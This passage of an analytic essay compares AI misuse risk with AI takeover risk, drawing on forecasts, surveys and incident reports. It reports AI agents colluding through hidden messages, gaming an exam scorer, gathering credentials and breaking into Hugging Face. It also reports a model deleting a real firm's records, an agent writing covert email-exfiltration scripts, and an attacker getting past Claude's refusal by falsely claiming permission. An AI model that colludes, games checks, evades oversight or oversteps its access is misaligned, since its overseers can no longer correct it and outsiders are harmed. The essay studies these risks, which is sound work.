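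*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a follow-up in which the institute tested this assumption. Before the trial's results came out, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted them. The median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, at 8 and 16. After the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

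That is a small change for people who had just learned that they were badly wrong about AI. This suggests that many of them base their estimate on something else, such as laboratory leaks, which the survey counts as "human-caused" along with deliberate attacks. They did expect real uplift to matter, and would put the risk at 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised success from 5 to 25 percent, and at 1.3 percent if half of the novices succeeded.

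| Estimate | Without strong AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, lone attackers, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | 1% a year |
| Righetti's reviewers, same event | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues' experts, any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25% to 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters, any human cause, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | 0.7% to 1.3% |

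These four figures agree rather well, but they aren't independent. Righetti also co-authored the survey and the laboratory trial, and he used the survey to build his chain. The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. Before the trial's results came out, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more.

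Over a decade, 0.2 percent a year adds up to about 2 percent, and 1 percent a year to nearly 10. These annual estimates are all well below the invented 2 and 12 percent a year, but they also cover less. Righetti leaves out large organised groups, states and every weapon except a contagious virus. The surveys leave out cyberattacks but include accidents, which a funder interested in misuse would want to subtract.

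In the survey by Williams and colleagues, experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent a year if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also had to keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts' estimates therefore imply that these safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. Nobody has tested this, but it is unusually direct support for the view that spending on preventing misuse can reduce the risk.

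### Hackers are already using AI

People already use AI in cyberattacks, so we don't have to guess whether anyone will try. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. For 146 of them, there is direct evidence of AI use from the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator. The site lists 27 attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 79 of the 2026 cases and none of the 2024 cases. The site counts published reports and warns that many attacks go unnoticed. Growing interest would also produce more reports, so the real increase could be smaller or larger than the counts show.

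Anthropic has a closer view of misuse because it can see what its customers ask for. *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Users it rated medium or high risk made up 33 percent of the cases in the first half of that period and 56 percent in the second. More users were also using AI for the later stages of an attack, inside a network they had already broken into, which used to require skill. Anthropic included only cases it knew a lot about, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who misuses its models.

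Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. The offenders include suspected state hackers, criminals, sellers of spyware and state propaganda institutions. The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* (2026) highlights a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 ministries, embassies and other organisations. In another case, thieves broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

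The defences inside the models work some of the time. *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a suspected ransomware criminal used Anthropic's Claude against six organisations in June 2026. During one intrusion, Claude refused to continue because nobody had confirmed permission to be in the system. The attacker opened a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude complied. At an Australian energy utility, Claude made a firewall unreachable while trying to change its settings. Such mistakes can expose an attacker, but at a power company they could also cause damage the attacker never intended.

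This record is much better than anything available for biology, but none of these cases is a catastrophe. They are thefts, spying and extortion, as were the unauthorised payments that The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reported in November. A ransomware gang wants its victim to survive and pay. Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires knowing how many capable attackers want to shut down a country's hospitals or power grid, and whether the damage would last. Criminal cases hardly help with that. Researchers can count attempted cyberattacks, but they have to guess at the step from an ordinary attack to a disaster. In biology they have to guess at the number of attempts, though they can at least measure some of the laboratory skill involved.

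### What the capability thresholds do and don't measure

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and set thresholds above which they promise stronger safeguards. By late 2026, models had crossed some of these thresholds but not others. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and the company limits access to the model's full hacking abilities. The evidence on biology is less clear. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 states that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

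Government testers have seen a similar jump in hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an attack on software that other organisations depend on, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for the attack, so the result is at least as worrying for misalignment as for misuse. Still, a model that can do this unprompted could presumably do it for a criminal who got past the filters.

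A threshold describes what a model can do, which is only one of the factors that determine the risk. Righetti wrote his report partly to connect capability to risk. He values the extra deaths in his scenario at about $100 billion a year, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But his estimate depends on his guess about how many people would try. If that guess is ten times too high, the risk is a tenth of his estimate, even though the model still passes the same test.

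Recorded misuse also lags behind the thresholds. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, and that was a case of copying a model's abilities. The thefts and intrusions of 2026 therefore show roughly what people do with models in the tier below.

### Why dangerous abilities spread

The second tier matters because today's best abilities end up there fairly soon. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. A terrorist only needs a model good enough to help with his particular attack, and that level stays fixed while the cost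 of reaching it falls.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to keep a dangerous AI ability away from terrorists forever would be oppressive and ineffective.

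Open-weight models shorten the time until dangerous capabilities are widely available, since most of the best Chinese models are free to download and only about six months behind the best American ones. No company monitors what people ask a downloaded model. The experts who expected safeguards to reduce the epidemic risk to 0.4 percent were assuming closed models. If a model that anyone can download reaches the same ability a year later, jailbreak protections will do little to reduce the risk. Checks on DNA orders would still work, because an attacker with a private copy of a model has to buy materials from a supplier.

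Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an AI ability first appearing and becoming widespread. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Hospitals can stockpile protective equipment, governments can fund faster vaccines and disease monitoring, and power companies can fix their security. AI companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a new ability for a year or so. Toner doesn't claim this will be enough, and she is pessimistic about our chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval.

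Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, and sometimes they get it first, as the makers of Firefox did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An essay from the blog The Course Correct argues that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. It defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, which depends on who is fighting and what the attacker wants. For example, a mountainous country can easily stop an invader from taking half its territory, but its small population is spread too thin to defend all of it. A defence can also make another kind of attack more attractive. If a country seals its borders, a neighbour with contagious weapons has less reason to fear that a disease it releases there will spread back.

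For the foundation's purposes, the case of a lone terrorist is simpler, because it is clear who is attacking, and the essay accepts that some defensive technology is promising there. Some defences still reach people much faster than others. A software company can send a security fix to millions of computers overnight, though many organisations will be slow to install it. A new vaccine has to go through trials and then be given to people. AI that speeds up the discovery of both software flaws and vaccines would therefore help defenders sooner against hackers than against an epidemic, unless governments had built up manufacturing capacity and stockpiles beforehand.

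### Power concentration needs a different estimate

None of this evidence gives the probability that a president or chief executive uses AI to escape the checks on their power. A trial that compares novices with and without AI can't measure it, because presidents and chief executives already have money, expertise and staff. Other people hold them back. Soldiers may refuse to fire, officials may leak the plan, and courts may rule against them. AI raises the probability of success mainly by making some of those people unnecessary, and how much that matters varies by country and company.

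The chain also works badly here because only a few dozen people at most lead a major power or a leading AI company. With 20 million science graduates, an average rate of attempts is useful even if nobody knows which of them are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten leaders each have a 1 percent chance of attempting a takeover in a given year and would succeed a fifth of the time. The total risk is 2 percent a year, the same as for the 20 groups at the start. But if one of the ten is determined to do it, the risk for that year is about 20 percent, and if none of them is, it is close to zero. An election or a change of chief executive could shift the true risk from one to the other. The attempts also aren't independent, since a leader who watches a rival get away with it may decide to follow.

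The frequency of past coups and of democracies sliding into authoritarian rule gives a starting point for estimating the probability of a permanent dictatorship made possible by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about democratic backsliding in the world's ten largest economies. But backsliding is usually partial, and voters have sometimes reversed it. A permanent dictatorship would be new, so an estimate based on past cases might be too high because the outcome is so extreme, or too low because earlier dictators always needed a loyal army and one with AI might not.

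Anthropic's September report provides some direct evidence of intent. Its cases include surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, and work by state propaganda institutions. They don't show whether the same tools would let a government that now faces elections avoid them.

A foundation that wants to reduce its uncertainty about bioterrorism can fund another laboratory trial with newer models. To reduce its uncertainty about power concentration, it would do better to pay people to find out who inside each company can retrain a model or remove its refusals, how many of them would have to agree, and whether anyone outside would notice. The answers are specific to each company and could change within a year.

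## Estimating the probability of loss of control, and reading surveys that rate both

To decide what share misuse deserves, the foundation needs to estimate the probability of AI takeover as well as the probability of misuse. A 1 percent yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic is a large part of the problem if takeover is about as likely, but a small part if takeover is ten times as likely. The probability of takeover is harder to estimate because there are no past takeovers to count and nobody can run a trial of one.

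People can still break it into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the argument for takeover as a series of claims, adapted from earlier work by Joe Carlsmith. Some AI systems will understand what they are and whether they are still in training, some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with ours, some of those will seek power, and this will permanently disempower humanity. For a funder, it helps to separate the points where people could intervene:

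$$p_{\text{takeover}} \approx k \times g \times u \times f$$

Here $k$ is the chance that developers build agents capable enough to overpower humanity, $g$ is the chance that such agents have unintended goals that lead them to seek power, $u$ is the chance that people fail to notice in time, and $f$ is the chance that they then fail to stop them. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

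Multiplying invented values of 80, 50, 40 and 30 percent gives about 5 percent. Raising the first by ten percentage points and the others by twenty gives 19 percent, while lowering them by the same amounts gives 0.4 percent. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach estimates that differ 45-fold. The factors also tend to be correlated, since an agent able to overpower humanity would probably be good at hiding its intentions and hard to shut down.

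Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied the probabilities of six such premises and got about 5 percent by 2070. Lower and higher values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent. He also reworded the premises to see whether the phrasing had swayed him. A shorter version still gave about 5 percent, but he doubted that this was much of a check because he was used to thinking in terms of his own premises. He deliberately left out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, so his is one of the few published figures that can be set beside an estimate of misuse without counting anything twice.

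### Evidence on the early steps

Until recently, most of the evidence came from experiments. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

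The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, with seven assessments, including demonstrations of models that pretended to share their trainers' goals. Two studies found reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way nobody intended. The only two studies of whether models can copy themselves without help gave conflicting evidence. The most rigorous study of situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances, gave evidence against models having it. None of the 19 studies scored well on realism, and they covered models only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues think realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly.

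The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provided some of the missing realism, because it happened on two companies' actual systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the AI agents involved were taking a very hard hacking exam with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents were supposed to work alone but found a way to leave each other messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covered only the agents' behaviour and mostly a single week, found that they mainly wanted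 to trick the exam's automatic scorer and rarely tried to deceive people.

The incident provides different evidence about each step of the chain. It is some evidence of capability, since the agents broke into real companies, but breaking into companies is still very far from being able to overpower humanity.

It provides more evidence about unintended goals. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is a small version of the behaviour expected under the takeover argument, in which power is useful whatever the goal. But the agents' goal was still to pass an exam, and they weren't very good at pursuing it. Most already had the right answers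 but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

The most worrying part is how long OpenAI took to notice. One of its teams saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was, so they fixed the immediate faults and restarted the tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face from July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI's own alarm didn't go off until July 19.

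The last step didn't fail: OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on the day of the alarm, and the agents had no apparent means of preventing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts an event as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the July incident doesn't qualify. The computer scientist Stuart Russell still calls it a "significant" loss of control in the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, because agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The disagreement is mostly about what "loss of control" means. The incident suggests that $u$, the chance that nobody notices in time, can be high at a well-funded company, but it offers much less evidence about $f$.

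The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic disclosed four other incidents between July and September, all during tests in which somebody had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target and deleted records there. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this misbehaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist manipulation.

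The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. With so many reports, most incidents must be minor, and more people were looking for them after July. People can also blame rogue AI for failures it didn't cause. When outages hit Microsoft, an airline and a bank in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, including a software bug and the installation of a router.

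### Bad engineering or bad goals?

Sceptics accept most of these facts but interpret them differently. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI argue that the July agents had no will of their own. The agents' training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment, and switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. A Bloomberg editorial, which The Korea Times published as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, likewise blames flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can fix with known security practices, such as better isolation and continuous monitoring.

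OpenAI gives nearly the same causes in its own account. But a system that learned to cheat because its training rewarded cheating is a fairly standard example of misalignment. People can worry that training gives a system goals its makers didn't intend without believing that the agents were conscious or had wishes in any deep sense. Such goals can be harmful even if we can explain how they arose.

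The sceptics have a stronger case about the later steps of the chain. Better isolation and monitoring would reduce both $u$ and $f$, and companies already know how to do much of this. It is less clear how far these measures will reduce them. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using for messages, but by July 8 the agents had found a new way to use it. Known practices work as long as the people who build the isolation stay ahead of the agents inside it, which gets harder as the agents improve.

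The Breakthrough Journal essay also finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and argues that attention to misalignment distracts from the "far more obvious" risk of misuse. Even if that is right, released models provide little evidence about the period before release, when a takeover would most likely begin. Developers test and use their most capable models internally during that period, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in July.

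People who work on these systems are generally more worried. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Paul Christiano, who once said a 10 percent chance of takeover was far too much, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Insiders know the models best, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take a job in AI safety.

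### A panel that rated both risks

Most of these sources cover only one of the two risks, which makes them awkward to compare. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a single panel of 272 experts about both in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey that prompted the TechTarget article discussed earlier. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

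The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming the world carries on as usual, then assuming governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

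| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

(The 17 percent for misalignment comes from adding the 8-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report to the 9 percent that remained.)

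At face value, both main kinds of misuse are about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The figures don't show that misuse is more likely. The 95 percent interval is 15.1 to 27.5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, which includes the figure for misalignment, and 12.1 to 24.8 percent for power centralisation. Different people also rated different risks, so part of any gap may come from who answered.

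If one treats the averages of 21 and 18 percent as probabilities, the chance of at least one of the two kinds of catastrophic misuse is between 21 and 39 percent. Adding them to get 39 percent would assume that the two never occur together, but the same events might count under both headings, for instance if a government used AI weapons to seize power. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined figure, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

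The categories also don't quite match the terms used so far. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes states' autonomous weapons as well as lone attackers. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is very different from a dictatorship. "Misalignment" includes any serious harm from AI that acts against human goals or values, even if nobody loses control permanently.

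"Dangerous capabilities" has the highest figure, but it can't be counted toward either misuse or misalignment, because the category covers abilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI help with a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The risks also overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people might deliberately release highly autonomous AI, in which case misuse would cause the loss of control.

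### How much the panel's figures can bear

The panel's financial threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction. In his September essay, Amodei warned that a stronger swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would meet the threshold even if nobody died. A series of criminal cyberattacks would also meet it if they did enough damage and the experts counted them together. In a pilot, Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at $10 billion and had to raise it, because some risks already do more damage than that every year. A threshold this low includes many events that someone worried about extinction would leave out, and a higher one could easily change the ranking.

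The percentages are averages of experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies, and they may all be too high. Even with mitigations, the panel gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. It is hard to see how offensive chatbot answers could have a 5 percent chance of killing a million people or doing comparable damage. Experts who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last one, for catastrophe, whatever the risk. If this habit added 5 points to each answer, removing them would leave 7 points for weapons and cyberattacks and 4 for misalignment. The size of any such effect is unknown, but it can make risks look more similar than the experts believe they are.

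The experts were specialists with no particular record of accurate forecasting, and some had nominated themselves for the survey. They rated only the risks they knew about, and people who study a danger may well be unusually afraid of it. The question about top concerns partly checks for this bias, because every expert saw all 24 risks and could choose three. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent). Misalignment wasn't in the top five. So the high ratings for misuse don't come only from misuse specialists.

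The previous section's forecasts of a deliberate or accidental epidemic are much lower. A risk of 0.2 percent a year is about 1 percent over five years, compared with the panel's 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel's category is much broader, since it includes hacking, state actors and purely financial losses, but non-biological catastrophes would have to account for almost all of the 21 percent to explain the difference.

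The drop in estimated risk between the two scenarios is more useful for comparing the risks. Mitigations removed about 43 percent of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, 39 percent from power centralisation and 47 percent from misalignment. So the experts thought both kinds of misuse could be reduced, but not much more easily than misalignment. But nobody told them which mitigations to imagine, so they may have had quite different policies in mind.

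### Tournaments and other surveys

Stricter definitions produce much lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (results published in 2023), in which participants tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. The tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, and forecasters put the probability of one by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they put the probability of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. These forecasts are old, and the people who made them hadn't seen anything like the agents of 2026.

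More recent forecasts are still low for this decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The institute has also started collecting forecasts from AI models. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), these forecasts put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent by 2050.

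AI researchers give much higher figures when the question sets no time limit. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the fourth survey by the research group AI Impacts, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 percent. About a quarter of the researchers said 25 percent or more.

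| Estimate | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | End of the century | About 10% |
| Carlsmith | Takeover by power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | End of the century | About 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-related catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 | 0.3% / 2% |
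| AI models, as Harford reports | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 / 2050 | Under 0.5% / under 5% |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Extinction or similar loss of human power | No date | Median 10% |

Ord's figure comes from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). Only Ord and Carlsmith clearly estimate misalignment on its own. An AI-designed plague that killed a billion people would count in the models' forecast, and a permanent AI-backed dictatorship might count in AI Impacts' survey. Anyone who treats the 10 percent median as the risk of misalignment and then adds a separate figure for misuse may therefore count some misuse twice. It is also a mistake to cite that median as evidence that misalignment dwarfs misuse, because the median may include some misuse.

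AI Impacts' survey also shows how much wording matters. The same group of researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast was 2098, 56 years later. Wording can presumably also have a large effect on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents people at the leading companies.

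Experts outside those companies disagree just as widely. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts on the probability of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent. Some respondents called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and others said nobody knows enough to give a number.

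### Do numbers like these mean anything?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, belongs with that third group. He called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford explains the difficulty through the work of Philip Tetlock, who held forecasters accountable by having them make measurable predictions with a fixed date, then waiting to see whether they came true. Waiting doesn't help when the prediction is that everyone will die. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific and lends authority to the claim, though no data support the number.

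These are good objections to quoting the number as a finding, but weaker objections to having one at all. A foundation that gives no money to work on misuse is assuming something about the relative size of the two risks, and leaving out the percentages hides that assumption. Harford also mentions a partial remedy. The institute's models also forecast smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, and those forecasts can be checked against what happens. A forecaster who does badly on small disasters deserves less trust about large ones. Doing well is weaker evidence, since a takeover could happen in a way that doesn't resemble smaller accidents.

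Differences in how easy risks are to investigate can also distort comparisons between them. Suppose people hear about several possible threats to humanity and give each a 10 percent chance of being real. Good evidence would lower that estimate to nearly zero for nine threats in ten and raise it to nearly 100 percent for the tenth. The threats that are easy to investigate therefore mostly drop off the list, while the hard ones stay at 10 percent for lack of evidence. Eventually, the list of top concerns will consist largely of threats that nobody knows how to investigate.

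The gap between estimates of AI takeover and bioterrorism may reflect how easy each risk is to study as well as how large it is. Forecasters lowered their estimate of a large outbreak after the laboratory trial with novices. No such trial is possible for a takeover, so estimates of takeover have had fewer chances to fall. Staying worried can still be rational. Someone who can't rule out a 10 percent risk should treat it as 10 percent, even while expecting that better evidence would probably lower it.

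The starting point also matters more when evidence is scarce. Some people start near 50 percent and ask for reasons to think AI won't kill everyone, while others start near zero and ask for reasons to think it will. If the available arguments change their estimates only a little, both groups will end up close to where they started, which may explain much of the disagreement among the Nordic researchers.

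Power concentration is about as hard to investigate as takeover, so weak evidence should be treated the same way in estimating both. A funder who keeps her estimate of takeover at 10 percent because no evidence rules it out can't put a permanent AI-backed dictatorship near zero because the evidence for it is thin. The panel's experts disagreed especially widely about both power centralisation and misalignment, which Saeri and colleagues attribute in both cases to the lack of historical base rates.

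Very low estimates of the risk from misuse or takeover have a related weakness, since the calculations behind them might be wrong. Suppose a careful chain of estimates puts some kind of attack at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that the chain leaves out something important, in which case the real risk is 2 percent. That possibility alone contributes 1 in 1,000 to the overall risk, ten times the original estimate.

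Comparing figures from a single source is safer for the foundation than picking one from each side. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is nearly seven times Righetti's figure for lone bioterrorists, which is 0.15 percent a year, or about 1.5 percent over the same period. But Carlsmith's 5 percent, spread evenly over the 48 years to 2070, is only about 0.1 percent a year, which is less than Righetti's figure. These comparisons mostly reflect how differently the three men make estimates, and they compare the end of humanity with an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. The 2025 panel at least used one scale for everything, and it rated misuse and misalignment roughly equally.

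## Setting the severity of each outcome

The 2025 panel rated every risk on one scale, but the top rating covers very unequal harms. Both $100 billion in losses and a million deaths qualify for it. US government agencies usually value a life saved at around $10 million, so $100 billion in losses is about as bad as 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of a million. Saeri and colleagues suggest in a footnote that worldwide authoritarian lock-in, which also gets the top rating, might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead. If so, harms with the same rating could differ by a factor of 10,000.

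The foundation needs a finer scale. It could count the death of everybody alive, about 8 billion people, as 1 and express other outcomes as fractions of that. A pandemic that kills 10 million people would then score 1/800, and a cyberattack that costs $100 billion would score 1/800,000.

### Counting the dead

A large cyberattack mainly harms people who depend on the hospitals, banks and power companies it hits. Recovery is very likely, because engineers can restore computers and fix the flaws that let the attacker in. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. His 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that once code costs almost nothing to write, developers will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. A hospital that can't afford security staff could have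 AI agents install its updates and watch its network all night. Barak expects some novel attacks in the short run, because attackers may adopt AI sooner.

The $100 billion estimate assumes an attack of a certain size, and it could be far too low if the target is a military. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that someone who hacks an automated military disables its owner and also gains control of its weapons. A cyberattack could therefore be the first step of a coup.

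A pandemic harms people everywhere, and the 10 million deaths are also an assumption. The forecasts discussed earlier set only a minimum toll, such as 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, and an engineered disease could kill far more. But killing everybody would be very hard. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Civilisation might not recover so easily, and nobody has tested how few people could rebuild it.

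For AI takeover, most of the evidence is one researcher's reasoning. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, and that everybody would die in about a quarter of cases. He reaches this by considering why an AI that had taken over would kill people:

- It might expand its industry until Earth became uninhabitable, which he thinks causes extinction in about 15 percent of takeovers.
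- It might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which adds about 4 percent.
- It might kill people to win or keep power, which adds about 5 percent.

These add up to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which brings the average across all takeovers to about half.

The extinction figure is no higher because the AI would give up so little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks it would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might save us. The AI might have such a preference from its training, or it might expect others, such as aliens, to reward it for sparing us. One reader put the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Levin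 also disagrees with Greenblatt, but for a different reason. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, he argues that humans would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He thinks that whether 25 or 90 percent would die matters little for what people should do now, because the survivors would have lost control of the future either way. This is a reason to look beyond the death toll when setting severity. The death toll is also a poor measure of how bad a permanent dictatorship would be, since a dictator might murder a large part of the population or keep nearly everybody alive and comfortable.

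### What a permanent dictatorship would cost

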